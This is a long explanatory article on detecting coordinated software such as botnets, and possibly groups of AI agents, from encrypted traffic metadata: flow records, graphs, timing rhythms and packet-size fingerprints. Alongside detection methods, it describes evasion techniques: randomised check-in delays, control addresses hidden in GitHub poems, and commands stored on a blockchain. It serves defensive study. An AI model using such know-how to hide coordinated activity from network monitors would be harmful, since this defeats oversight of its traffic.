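# Detecting coordinated networks of software agents from traffic structure, without reading their messages

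## What an observer can record when messages are encrypted

Traffic analysis is the study of who communicates with whom, when, how often and with how much data. It doesn't require reading the messages, so it still works when they are encrypted. Network defenders use it to find groups of machines that act together, usually botnets, which are groups of compromised machines (bots) controlled by a single operator. The same kind of evidence may also be relevant to groups of AI agents that divide a task. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out.

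*The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas and colleagues, 2013), a US National Security Agency brochure, compares traffic analysis to reading envelopes. Someone who sees only the address, return address and date stamp can work out a person's bank, doctor and friends, and a run of letters from doctors and insurers may reveal a serious illness. Privacy objections to traffic analysis start from inferences like these.

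### One flow record, field by field

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the addresses and other details that routers need, and a payload, which holds the content. A monitoring device can group the packets of one connection and write a one-line summary of them, called a flow record. The record includes the connection's addresses, ports, protocol, times, and packet and byte counts, but none of its content.

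*Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exchanging flow records, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. The five traditional properties are source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. (A port is a number that identifies which program on a machine should receive the data.) Together they identify one direction of a connection, so a two-way exchange yields two records unless the software joins them.

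The record below comes from *Flow log record examples* in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The hosting company IONOS documents the same field order.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 | Version of the record format |
| Account | 123456789010 | The customer's account |
| Interface | eni-1235b8ca123456789 | The virtual network card where AWS recorded the traffic |
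| Source address | 172.31.16.139 | The machine that sent the packets |
| Destination address | 172.31.16.21 | The machine that received them |
| Source port | 20641 | A temporary number on the sender's side |
| Destination port | 22 | The usual port for SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login |
| Protocol | 6 | TCP, which delivers data complete and in order |
| Packets | 20 | Number of packets |
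| Bytes | 4249 | Amount of data |
| Start | 1418530010 | 14 December 2014, 04:06:50 UTC, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| End | 1418530070 | Sixty seconds later |
| Action | ACCEPT | The network's access rules let the traffic through |
| Status | OK | Logging worked normally |

An analyst learns from this that one machine sent another packets averaging about 212 bytes over the remote login port, within a minute. The analyst can't read the commands, but the counts narrow down what the activity could be. In another of the AWS examples, a client sends a server 23.3 million bytes in three minutes and receives 63,388 bytes back, which looks like some kind of bulk upload.

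Flow records leave out the size and timing of individual packets. An observer who captures every packet header has both, and they can reveal a lot. *Introducing Traffic Analysis* (Danezis and Clayton, 2007) describes work on SSH, which in interactive use sends each keystroke as a separate packet. An observer can count these packets to learn the length of any password the user types during the session.

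Flow records take up little storage. To test *BotMiner*, a system for finding botnets, Gu, Perdisci and colleagues (2008) monitored part of the Georgia Tech campus network for ten days in late 2007. The network carried between 23 million and 110 million flows a day, but the compressed records took up at most a gigabyte a day, so the researchers could have kept weeks or months of history.

### From records to a communication graph

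Suppose a network monitor in a small office writes the six records below. A, B and C are office computers, X and Y are servers outside the office, and the packet and byte counts cover both directions. Port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

| Time | From | To | Port | Packets | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | A | X | 443 | 12 | 1,840 |
| 09:00:04 | B | X | 443 | 12 | 1,846 |
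| 09:00:07 | C | X | 443 | 12 | 1,838 |
| 09:03:41 | A | Y | 443 | 310 | 402,117 |
| 09:05:02 | A | X | 443 | 12 | 1,840 |
| 09:06:15 | B | C | 22 | 20 | 4,249 |

A communication graph has a node for each machine or account and an edge between any two that exchanged traffic. These six records give five nodes and five edges: A–X, B–X, C–X, A–Y and B–C. The edge A–X stands for two connections, and the analyst can label it with their times and sizes.

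X is the obvious place to look first because three computers contacted it within five seconds and exchanged almost the same amount of data with it, and A contacted it again after five minutes. Bots check in with their operator's server in much this way, but so do office computers checking for new mail or software updates. The six records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026), a study of traffic between AI agents, formally defines a graph built from observed traffic. Each message m leaves a visible descriptor, obs(m) = (src, dst, t, ℓ, d), which records its two endpoints, time, length and direction. The graph is G = (V, E), where V is the set of identifiers that appear in the traffic and E is the set of observed contacts. The identifiers are addresses or names, and matching them to actual machines or operators is a further step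 that can go wrong.

### What encryption hides and what routing needs

Most encrypted web traffic uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. TLS hides the messages, and its current version, 1.3, also hides most of the opening exchange between client and server, including the certificate that proves the server's identity. For years, though, the client's first message carried the name of the requested site in readable form. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a March 2026 standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, calls that name perhaps the most sensitive item that TLS 1.3 left unencrypted and specifies a way to encrypt it.

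An observer can still learn the site's name if the client sends an unencrypted query to the domain name system (DNS), which clients usually ask to translate the name into an address before connecting. The server's address may also be enough to identify the site. The new standard works better where one provider serves many sites from the same address, because an observer can then identify the provider but not the site. Those sites appear in the communication graph as one large node instead of many small ones.

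The addresses must stay visible because routers need them to deliver packets. As Dangol argues, this makes the secrecy of messages independent of the secrecy of the graph. Even perfect encryption of the six connections above would not remove any edges from the graph. Relays can change which pair of addresses appears on a given link, but each link still connects two addresses.

### Samples, shared addresses and vantage points

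Real records are less complete than the office example. Routers on fast links often lack the processing power to count every packet, so they count a sample. On 10-gigabit networks, the norm is 1 packet in 100 or 1 in 1,000, according to O'Reilly's *Packet-Sampled Flows*. Sampling at these rates misses most small transfers but still records large ones. With random sampling of 1 in 100, a 12-packet connection appears in the record with probability 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, while the 310-packet connection from A to Y appears about 96% of the time. The chance that all three edges to X appear is only about 1 in 360. *Investigating the Effect of Traffic Sampling* reports experiments in which short malicious flows were likely to go unnoticed even at 1 in 10.

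Repeated contact makes up for some of the loss. If A contacts X every five minutes all day, it makes 288 connections, of which about 33 should appear in the records. The edge between A and X is then almost certain to be recorded, but the five-minute interval is much harder to detect.

Address sharing causes a different problem by making many computers look like one. An office router commonly replaces the internal addresses of all its computers with one public address, a practice called network address translation. The operator of X would then see four connections from one address, and the three edges would become one. Internet providers do the same to their customers on a much larger scale. Giotsas and Fayed report in *One IP address, many users*, an October 2025 post from the internet company Cloudflare, that hundreds or even thousands of users share a single address in some cases.

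Analysts can sometimes distinguish machines that share an address. Danezis and Clayton describe a method by Steven Bellovin that relied on Windows numbering its outgoing packets in sequence. When plotted over time, the numbers fell along separate lines, roughly one for each Windows machine behind the shared address. Many systems now scramble these numbers.

How much of the graph an observer can draw depends most on the vantage point, which is where in the network the observer records traffic. In the office example, an observer at each of four vantage points would draw a different graph.

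| Vantage point | Visible | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company's gateway | A, B and C as separate machines (if the monitor sits inside the address translation), with their contacts to X and Y | B–C, which never leaves the office; other organisations' contacts with X |
| The office's internet provider | One office address in contact with X and Y; other customers' contacts with X | Which office computer made each connection; many short connections, if the provider samples |
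| The company that hosts X | Connections to X from anywhere on the internet | A–Y, unless it also hosts Y; B–C |
| The service on X | Its own connections, with their content after decryption | Everything else |

Observers at a gateway may also choose to keep only some of the traffic. Gu and colleagues kept only connections that a campus machine had opened to the outside, which removed about 90% of the flows, mostly traffic between campus machines.

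Hosting companies can see more than most observers. AWS, for instance, can log traffic on both sides of its own address translation, and so trace a shared public address back to the individual customer machine. A few such companies also serve much of the public infrastructure for AI agents. Dangol took 1,424 endpoints from the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to tools, and looked up who hosts them. Cloudflare alone served 42%, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together accounted for 75%. Such a provider sees the connections to the endpoints it serves, but not the callers' other activity.

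### Botnets and their two forms of control

Gu and colleagues define a botnet as a coordinated group of malware instances that an operator controls through command channels. Because this definition requires coordination, they would count the bots as isolated infections if the operator gave each one its own orders through its own channel.

Under central control, the bots take orders from a command-and-control server. For a long time, they usually did this over Internet Relay Chat, an early chat system, where each bot logged into a channel and read its instructions. Many operators later switched to ordinary web traffic, which most networks let through. Central control is simple to run, and it produces a convergence point, a destination contacted by many machines that otherwise seem unrelated. It is also fragile, because the operator can no longer command the infected machines once defenders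 take down the server.

Peer-to-peer control avoids that weakness because the bots pass messages among themselves and need no central server. The operator of Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in January 2007, published a file of commands on the network under particular search keys. Each bot repeatedly queried its neighbours for those keys until it found the file, and between queries it exchanged short messages with its peers to keep the connections open. Different bots had different neighbours, so no single destination stood out. *Detecting Coordinated Attacks with Traffic Analysis* (Borisov, 2010) notes that each bot looks unremarkable on its own, so defenders can see the pattern only across the network as a whole.

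### From radio intelligence to network security

Armies developed traffic analysis for use against radio, which anyone in range can pick up. Borrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that in 1917 and 1918 it located 50 to 60% of the German divisions and other groupings on the British front. Radio stations fanned out from a headquarters to its corps, divisions and regiments, so a map of the stations also showed how the army was organized. In 1941 British analysts reconstructed the German air force's radio network. According to Danezis and Clayton, this confirmed that a unit had nine aircraft rather than twelve, which improved the estimate of the air force's total strength.

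The method also led to a serious error at the Battle of Jutland. On the morning of 31 May 1916, Thomas Jackson, the British director of naval operations, asked his analysts about the callsign DK, which direction finding had placed in the port of Wilhelmshaven. They replied that it belonged to the German commander, Admiral Scheer. Jackson concluded that the German fleet was still in port and told the British commanders, and Admiral Jellicoe delayed his advance. But Scheer was at sea. He used another callsign there and left DK at headquarters to disguise his movements. The direction finding was accurate, but Jackson wrongly assumed that Scheer was wherever his callsign was. An observer of internet traffic makes the same kind of mistake by assuming that a shared address belongs to one machine.

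Traffic data appealed to armies partly because machines can collect and map it automatically, whereas breaking a cipher takes great effort and may fail, and listening to radio messages takes skilled people. Intelligence services therefore used it to choose targets for closer surveillance. Borisov traces how traffic analysis later spread to computer science, first to research on anonymous communication and then to network security.

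Intrusion detectors had long searched payloads for signatures, which are patterns known from earlier attacks. The botnet detector Rishi, for example, looked for nicknames that bots typically used in chat channels. This technique was becoming less effective, so network security needed methods that did not read payloads. A new attack has no signature yet, polymorphic malware changes its code from copy to copy, and encryption makes the payload unreadable. Signatures are still useful, and Gu and colleagues built part of BotMiner on Snort, a signature-based detector. A defender who relied on signatures alone, however, needed new ones each time an operator changed protocol.

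### Related, automated, harmful

An alarm about a group of machines can rest on three separate claims: that the machines are related, for example by a common operator or task; that programs, not people, drive their traffic; and that they do harm. Evidence for one claim is often no evidence for another, though the three are easy to confuse.

Two machines can be related even if neither is automated. At a summer camp for hackers, Alberto Escudero Pascual recorded which wireless access points visitors' devices used as people carried them from talk to talk. Danezis and Clayton report that when two devices moved around the camp together more often than expected by chance, this suggested a social tie between their owners.

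Automation does not imply harm either. For example, a weather station on a military network sends an encrypted report containing only weather data every hour, more regularly than any human typist would.

Malicious activity on two computers does not show that they are coordinated. Two computers in the same office may carry different malware that serves different criminals for different purposes. An analyst who reported them as one botnet would be wrong, even though both infections are real.

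Gu and colleagues built this separation into their detector, BotMiner. Chat clients and file-sharing programs can communicate much as bots do, so BotMiner did not treat similar traffic alone as proof. A second monitor checked for signs of attack, such as scanning and spam, and BotMiner reported a group only where the two kinds of evidence overlapped.

### How to measure a detector

Researchers score detectors by counting right and wrong decisions. The detection rate is the share of true cases that a detector flags, so a detector that catches three bots out of four has a rate of 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

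A detector with a low false-positive rate can still have poor precision. On the worst of its ten days on the campus network, BotMiner wrongly flagged 9 of 871 machines, a false-positive rate of about 1%. If four bots had also been present and BotMiner had caught them all, only 4 of the 13 flagged machines would have been bots, a precision of 31%. Precision falls further as true targets become rarer. The number of errors also depends on whether machines or groups are counted. The nine machines formed four groups, so an analyst investigating group by group would have had four false alarms to clear that day.

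## Many machines contacting one server

Server X in the office example was a small convergence point. In a communication graph, a convergence point is the centre of a star, with edges to many nodes that have few edges to one another. A control server for 5,000 bots has 5,000 such edges, which makes it easy to notice.

Operators accept the exposure of a central server because central control is fast and simple. In *The Zombie Roundup*, Cooke, Jahanian and McPherson (2005) rated peer-to-peer botnets as harder to detect and destroy than centralized ones, but more complex to design and slower to pass on messages. They also considered a botnet in which no bot knows of more than one other. It would survive the loss of almost any member, but its bots would have to scan the internet at random to pass on a message, which would be very slow and could reveal them.

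### Early botnets on chat servers

The first bots on Internet Relay Chat (IRC) were harmless. Eggdrop, written in 1993, helped people run busy chat channels. Later programs attacked other users and the chat servers, and their authors began to infect strangers' computers to strengthen the attacks. By 2005 most known bots received commands over IRC, sometimes from the title of a channel.

Defenders could watch port 6667, the usual port for IRC, and search the messages for known commands. To test this approach, Cooke and colleagues put unprotected Windows computers online and waited for attackers to infect them. In 12 runs, most of them 12 to 72 hours long, the computers often joined several botnets at once, and at least three of the botnets used ports other than 6667. Control connections lasted from less than a second to more than nine hours, and the amount of data they carried varied just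 as widely. The researchers found no simple property of a single connection that marked it as control traffic. They recommended starting from other signs of infection, such as scanning, and working back to the control channel.

Backbone operators reported that botnets were shrinking. Some had 80,000 to 140,000 members a few years earlier, but by 2005 a few hundred to a few thousand was common. In a smaller botnet, fewer machines contact the server, so the star they form in the traffic is smaller and easier to miss.

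### From all traffic to one server

Strayer, Lapsely and colleagues, in *Botnet Detection Based on Network Behavior*, tried to find a botnet's control server without reading messages, relying on port numbers or waiting for an attack. Their system first discards most flows with quick tests, so that few enough remain to compare in pairs.

They used packet headers recorded on Dartmouth College's wireless network between November 2003 and February 2004 as background traffic. To create the botnet traffic, they rewrote a widespread bot called Kaiten without its attack functions, ran it on ten machines controlled through one chat server, and merged the resulting traffic into the Dartmouth data. Of the 539 botnet flows, 42 carried control traffic. They then used five filters to reduce the data.

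| Filter | What it removes | Flows left |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Everything except TCP | 1,337,098 |
| Completed connections | Port scans and failed attempts | 786,629 |
| Data rate | Bulk transfers (over 8 kilobits a second, with at least 50 packets) | 763,125 |
| Packet size | Flows whose packets average more than 300 bytes | 717,521 |
| Duration | Flows with fewer than 2 packets or shorter than 60 seconds | 36,228 |

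The filters kept all 42 control flows. The duration filter removed most of the discarded flows, but it relies on chat bots staying connected. It would remove the flows of a bot that checks in over the web for a few seconds.

The next stage is supposed to keep only chat-like flows. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on properties such as duration, bytes per packet and packets per second. Naive Bayes recognized 41 of the 42 control flows but let through 11,004 of 36,136 other flows, or about 30%. The other two missed 20% and 28% of the control flows. The results depended heavily on the training data. The researchers skipped this stage in their final test because it filtered out part of the botnet.

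The correlation stage looks for flows that behave alike at the same moment. A chat server copies each message to everyone in the channel, so traffic to all the bots should rise and fall together. The system describes each flow by running averages and variances of its timing and packet sizes. It then calculates a distance between two flows:

d = √ Σᵢ ( |aᵢ − bᵢ| / (aᵢ + bᵢ) )²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two flows' values for property i. Average packet sizes of 80 and 100 bytes differ by 20/180, or 0.11, on this scale, while 80 and 1,200 bytes differ by 0.88. Dividing by the sum keeps a property with large values from outweighing the others.

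At the moment the researchers chose, 95 of the filtered flows were active, including 20 control flows, one in each direction for each bot. Nine connections formed a tight cluster well separated from the rest, and all nine belonged to the botnet. The final stage drew the endpoints of these connections as a graph and picked the node with the most incoming edges, which was the control server.

The system missed only the tenth bot, which ran outside the researchers' building. Its traffic took a different route, so its timing didn't match. Most bots in a real botnet are scattered like the tenth one, so a backbone observer should expect to miss far more than one in ten. The test more closely resembles a campus or company network with several infected machines behind the same gateway.

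The pipeline does not test for harm. Ten people in an ordinary chat channel also receive the same messages at the same time, and their traffic would form much the same star around the server. Strayer and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list of machines to examine more closely, or to watch in case an attack follows.

### From suspicious machines to their controller

Karasaridis, Rexroad and Hoeflin (2007), in *Wide-Scale Botnet Detection and Characterization*, worked in the opposite direction on the network of a large internet provider. They began with reports of machines that scanned ports, sent spam or viruses, or took part in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Their method has four steps:

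1. Collect the flow records of the suspicious machines.
2. Keep the flows that could carry control traffic, because they use a chat port, resemble chat in their packet and byte counts, or lead to a server that several suspects contact.
3. Group these flows by server address and port, and count the suspects that use each server.
4. Rank the servers by the number of suspects and by how closely their traffic fits a model of chat traffic.

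The researchers checked the resulting alerts against message content and put the false-positive rate below 2%.

Starting with suspicious machines makes the search much smaller and supplies the evidence of harm that Strayer's pipeline lacks. But the search can't begin until the botnet's machines do something suspicious, which they won't while its operator is holding them in reserve.

### How many coincidences to expect

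Suppose a detector flags twenty machines, and five of them have contacted the same server. Whether five is enough to matter depends on how popular the server is.

If a share p of all machines use the server, and the twenty use it independently of one another, the chance that at least five of them do is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σₖ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines from twenty. For a server that 1% of machines use, the first term is 15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 1.33 in a million, and the remaining terms bring the total to about 1.4 in a million.

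| Share of all machines that use the server | Expected users among the twenty | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.4 in a million |
| 10% | 2 | 4.3% |
| 30% | 6 | 76% |
| 60% | 12 | 99.97% |

The analyst didn't pick the server in advance, though, so must allow for all the servers that could have produced a match. Among 100,000 servers that each have 1% of machines as users, the expected number reaching five machines by chance is about 0.14, so a match is worth investigating. With a threshold of three machines, the expected number is about 100. For a server that 60% of machines use, five is unremarkable because more would be expected by chance.

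The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the machines contact the server independently, because flagged machines are seldom a random sample. Suppose all twenty are security cameras, and 30% of cameras contact a particular manufacturer's server, although only 1% of all machines do. The 30% row of the table then applies, and the chance that five or more of the twenty contact the server is 76% instead of 1.4 in a million. An analyst therefore needs to know what share of machines of the same kind contact the server. Even a tiny probability only rules out coincidence, since the machines may still have an innocent reason to share a server.

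### Popular servers and innocent stars

Update servers are probably the hardest innocent case to distinguish. Many machines run the same program, which contacts the same server on a schedule, exchanges a small message and sometimes downloads a file. An update service is a form of central control, since a company uses its server to make machines fetch and run code. The machines' owners agreed to this, but a flow record can't show that they did.

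Popular websites are easier to rule out as coordination, because people visit them at irregular times and load varying amounts of data. Content-delivery networks are harder because they serve copies of many customers' sites, so twenty machines that contact one shared address may be visiting twenty unrelated sites. The same network may also serve one site from many addresses, which splits a real convergence point into several smaller ones. Many AI agents call the same few model providers, so unrelated agents can also contact the same servers.

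Ignoring popular or trusted destinations removes many false alarms, but many harmless stars remain around less well-known servers. Strayer and colleagues suggested using a list of known good sites, such as eBay, for this filtering.

In *Finding IRC-like Meshes Sans Layer 7 Payloads*, Dua, Binkley and Singh searched the live network of Portland State University for stars, outside servers that each exchanged small amounts of data with at least two campus machines over an hour. They filtered out web servers by the number of connections, since a browser usually opens many and a chat program keeps one open. On a normal school day, the system still found about 20 stars in the morning and 40 in the afternoon. In one afternoon hour, about three quarters were chat services, including ten for Microsoft's MSN chat and five for IRC. Encrypted links to remote networks involved the most machines, so ranking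 the stars by size would have placed them above any small botnet. Another star puzzled the researchers until they traced it to a telephone management system at Oregon State University.

To pick out likely botnets, they re-sorted the list by how many machines in each star had been scanning. In their experience, a star with three or more scanning members was very probably a botnet. This extra evidence, which Karasaridis and colleagues also used, fails for a botnet that hasn't yet attacked anyone.

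Larger networks produce more false alarms. *DISCLOSURE* (Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2012) searched for control servers in the flow records of a university network and a major internet provider. The provider's records covered only one flow in 10,000. The system examined how each server's clients behaved, assuming that bots run the same program and keep contacting their server at night, when people mostly don't. It recognized about 65% of known control servers at a false-positive rate of 1%.

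At that rate, a network with 100,000 harmless servers would produce 1,000 false alarms. Bilge and colleagues therefore added outside reputation scores, including one for the networks that host the suspected servers. They checked alerts manually and confirmed 20 control servers in the university's traffic and 91 in the provider's that nobody had previously identified.

### Control through trusted services

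Operators can also exploit lists of trusted sites by hiding information on a listed site. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes PoeLLM, malware that infects exposed AI services and other open-source software. Its bots read a poem on GitHub, a popular site for sharing code. They take four words from fixed places and use a built-in dictionary to convert each one to a number ("driver" becomes 92). The four numbers form the control server's address. The operator has edited the poem 11 times, each time sending the bots to a new server.

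As early as 2005, Cooke and colleagues caught bots that read server addresses from popular message boards. In both cases the trusted site provides only the address. The bots must then contact the control server, so their connections still converge there.

Aeternum does without that last step. According to The Hacker News' *Aeternum C2 Botnet Stores Encrypted Commands on Polygon Blockchain to Evade Takedown* (2026), its operators write encrypted commands to Polygon, a public blockchain, and the bots read them through public access points. The bots still converge on the same servers, but those servers also handle traffic from many legitimate Polygon applications, and defenders can't simply shut them down.

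Other malware uses the services of large technology companies or imitates them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (July 2026) reports that Google disabled accounts and services through which a proxy network called NetNut controlled malware. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes malware that disguises its check-ins as requests to a language model.

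A botnet can also make its own control domain popular. Kimwolf, which infected more than two million Android devices, mostly cheap television boxes, generated so many lookups that one of its control domains overtook Google in Cloudflare's ranking of the top 100 domains in October 2025. Cloudflare removed the domain from the list, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) recounts, but until then a filter that automatically trusted the top 100 would have treated it as safe.

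### Recent investigations from backbone data

Few observers see enough traffic to watch a whole botnet contact one server. One is Lumen, a US company that operates long-distance internet links. Lumen said in April 2026 that it monitored more than 200 billion flow sessions and 46,000 control servers a day. Its research team, Black Lotus Labs, has published several investigations that began with a pattern in flow records and then needed other evidence.

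The discovery of the KadNap malware closely fits this pattern. Black Lotus Labs' *Silence of the hops* (2026) reports that in August 2025 an algorithm detected more than 10,000 Asus devices communicating with the same set of servers. Flow records don't include a device's make, so even this first alert depended on additional data. The researchers then found a malicious file connected to the servers and analyzed how it worked. Spur, a company that tracks proxies, linked the servers to a criminal service that sold access to the infected devices.

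KadNap's operators had tried to avoid this kind of detection. Their bots located the control servers through a peer-to-peer network, whose traffic was mixed in with that of the file-sharing system BitTorrent. But once the bots had an address, they connected to the server directly, and those connections exposed the botnet. The peer-to-peer network also had a weakness, because every sample the researchers examined passed through the same two machines just before reaching a control server. KadNap bots contacted public time servers too, but so many other devices use those servers that this shared contact would have been useless as evidence. The report doesn't say how many harmless clusters the same algorithm has flagged.

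PoeLLM was discovered through one compromised company gateway. In early June 2026, the gateway contacted an unfamiliar server and soon afterwards began scanning for other vulnerable devices, according to Help Net Security. Black Lotus Labs traced the activity to thousands of victims. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that the main thing the first 900 had in common was contact with a Russian cryptocurrency-mining service. This contact suggested a motive, but it didn't prove that a machine was infected, because the service may also have willing customers. The researchers needed a malware sample to decode the poem. They believe with moderate confidence that the operator is Italian, based on comments in the code and flow records leading to an administrative server in Italy (Ankura, 2026).

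The difficult question about Kimwolf was whether it had the same operators as an earlier botnet, Aisuru. Black Lotus Labs started from a known Aisuru server, traced remote logins to further infrastructure, and blocked traffic to more than 550 control nodes of the two botnets. However, the evidence for common operators came largely from elsewhere. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026), the Chinese security firm XLab had suspected a link because the two programs shared code changes, and considered the link confirmed when it saw one internet address distributing both.

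Public records listed that address under Resi Rack, a hosting company in Utah. Its co-founder said that a customer had been leasing the server. KrebsOnSecurity found that a member of a chat group for proxy sellers had posted the same address two weeks before XLab's observation. The company's co-founders belonged to the group. A flow record would show only that infected devices had contacted a machine at Resi Rack.

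### One server, several operators

A shared server is weaker evidence of a shared operator when criminals rent machines to one another. This is now normal among residential proxy services, which relay customers' traffic through home internet connections. In July 2026 Black Lotus Labs reported tracking nearly 20 million addresses a day in more than 30 malicious proxy botnets. Its algorithms flag unusual clusters in backbone traffic, and its analysts then check public malware databases and the services' own websites. Vague claims about "ethical" proxies on those websites are a warning sign.

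Most of the large services both run their own botnets and resell other people's. Spur's data listed nearly 75% of the victims of one botnet, G3Proxy, under NetNut. Black Lotus Labs concluded that NetNut was probably reselling those machines, directly or through another service, but did not conclude that it controlled G3Proxy. Dutch police said another service, ASOCKS, had 17 million addresses, whereas Black Lotus Labs saw a botnet of only 100,000 to 200,000. Many devices also carry several infections at once, so one home router can belong to several stars.

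Espionage groups share suppliers as well. Black Lotus Labs' *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) describes a private supplier, possibly based in Nanjing, that provides relays and scanning tools to various Chinese groups. Two intrusions that pass through the same relay may therefore come from different groups with different targets.

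## Recognising a control channel by its timing and packet sizes

When only one computer in a company is infected, the traffic at the company's gateway does not form a star, in which many machines connect to one server. It shows one machine exchanging encrypted data with one server, as office computers do all day. An analyst may still recognise the connection, because the bot runs the same program each time and usually follows the same routine.

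Many infected computers sit behind network address translation, which stops a server from opening a connection to them, so the bot has to contact the server to get commands. According to *BotFinder* (Tegeler, Fu and colleagues, 2012), frequent contact lets the botnet react quickly but also gives defenders more traffic to notice.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for testing a company's defences, and attackers use it too. Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Striking Back At Cobalt*, divide its control traffic into four steps:

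1. The program on the infected computer contacts the server, identifies itself and asks for commands.
2. The server replies with commands or, if it has none, with a standard answer.
3. After running a command, the program sends back the output in a new request.
4. The server may send a final answer.

When the operator has no orders, the exchange ends at step 2, and an observer sees a small request and a small reply. If there are orders, a large upload may follow. Web browsing, by contrast, mostly consists of small requests and large replies.

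### Measuring a rhythm

The table below shows six contact times for each of three callers. The first continues the pattern of computer A, which contacted server X at 09:00:02 and 09:05:02 in the office example. The second is a bot that varies its five-minute interval by up to 50% either way, and the third is a person using a website.

| Caller | Contact times | Gaps in seconds | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
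|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 09:00:02, 09:05:02, 09:10:03, 09:15:02, 09:20:01, 09:25:02 | 300, 301, 299, 299, 301 | 0.003 |
| Random delay | 09:00:02, 09:03:32, 09:10:07, 09:15:37, 09:18:22, 09:25:02 | 210, 395, 330, 165, 400 | 0.32 |
| Person | 09:00:02, 09:00:06, 09:00:17, 09:17:17, 09:17:24, 09:25:02 | 4, 11, 1,020, 7, 458 | 1.33 |

The average gap is 300 seconds for all three callers, so it can't distinguish them. The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from that average, and dividing it by the average makes fast and slow rhythms comparable. Tegeler and colleagues convert this ratio into a score, exp(−2.5 × ratio), which is 0.99, 0.45 and 0.04 for the three callers.

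If a bot varies its check-in interval by up to a share r in either direction, with every delay in that range equally likely, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean is about r/√3. This ratio is 0.12 for a variation of 20% and 0.58 for 100%. It is about 1 for contacts at entirely random moments, and often higher for people because they click in bursts. Random delay therefore makes a bot harder to detect, but it has to be large before the bot's timing looks like a person's. Active Countermeasures, a security company, tested its own tools in *Malware of the Day* using a 30-second check-in with 25% random delay. The gaps ranged from 22 to 30 seconds, and the software still flagged the traffic.

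Long silences distort the ratio more. If a laptop calls a server exactly every 300 seconds for eight hours and then sleeps for sixteen, that one long gap raises the ratio from 0 to about 6.5.

A Fourier transform copes better because it tests each possible rhythm separately. Heard, Rubin Delanchy and Lawson, in *Filtering automated polling traffic in NetFlow data*, write a 1 for every second in which a computer contacted a given server and a 0 for every other second. They then calculate the strength of each frequency f over T seconds:

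S(f) = | Σₜ (xₜ − x̄) e^(−2πift) |² / T

Here xₜ is the 1 or 0 for second t, and x̄ is the average. Applying the formula is like winding the timeline around a dial that takes 1/f seconds per turn. Contacts 300 seconds apart land at the same point on a 300-second dial and add up, but on most other dials they scatter and largely cancel out. A connection counts as periodic if one frequency holds a large enough share of the total strength.

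Counting every connection instead of writing a 1 can produce a false rhythm. One computer made 176 connections to an online library in three short bursts, 64 and 48 seconds apart. Both gaps are multiples of 16, so when Heard and colleagues counted every connection, the calculation showed a strong 16-second rhythm.

Detecting programs that connect only every few minutes or hours requires long recordings. In *Low-Rate, Flow-Level Periodicity Detection*, Bartlett, Heidemann and Papadopoulos used at least 12 hours of traffic, and could find a rhythm when it made up at least 5 to 10% of the connections under study. A full day or two of traffic works better because it includes the quiet hours of the night. Their method also estimates when a rhythm began, which could help date an infection.

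### Mail clients and update checkers

To separate scheduled traffic from human activity, Heard and colleagues studied 97 days of traffic from one busy computer at Imperial College London that they believed to be uninfected. More than 80% of its 2.6 million outgoing connections went to servers it contacted periodically. It called a Dropbox server about every 56 seconds, a Microsoft server every 304 seconds and the webmail service mail.live.com every 308 seconds. An analyst looking only at timing could not tell the webmail traffic from that of a bot that checks in every five minutes.

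Bartlett and colleagues list system updates, news readers and mail checks alongside keyloggers and botnets as sources of periodic traffic. In *Modeling, Analysis, and Characterization of Periodic Traffic on a Campus Edge Network*, Haffey, Arlitt and Williamson (2018) report periodic traffic at the University of Calgary from games, cloud services and file-sharing programs as well as from botnets. Arnaldo Lucas (2023) trained a neural network to find check-ins; most of those it found were legitimate, and only a handful looked suspicious.

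Regular timing shows that traffic is automated, but harmless software also checks in regularly, so detection systems for large networks treat timing only as a starting point. *Baywatch* describes eight filtering steps that remove legitimate check-ins from more than 30 billion web events on a company network. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* adds a ranking stage, which picked out 1,387 malicious domains in ten months of traffic from two campuses.

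### CoCoSpot and the first eight messages

Message lengths can distinguish programs that communicate on the same schedule. A bot and its server often begin with a fixed exchange, such as one that proves their identities, and encrypting the messages usually leaves their lengths recognizable. Dietrich, Rossow and Pohlmann (2012), in *CoCoSpot*, used the lengths of the first eight messages as a fingerprint. They defined a message as everything one side sends before the other answers, so the sequence of lengths also reflects the order of requests and replies.

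These are four of their control flows, from two families of malware:

| Family | Lengths of the first eight messages, in bytes |
|---|---|
| Virut | 68, 588, 9, 10, 9, 10, 9, 10 |
| Virut | 67, 260, 9, 10, 9, 10, 9, 10 |
| Palevo | 21, 21, 30, 197, 32, 10, 23, 10 |
| Palevo | 21, 21, 30, 283, 21, 10, 23, 10 |

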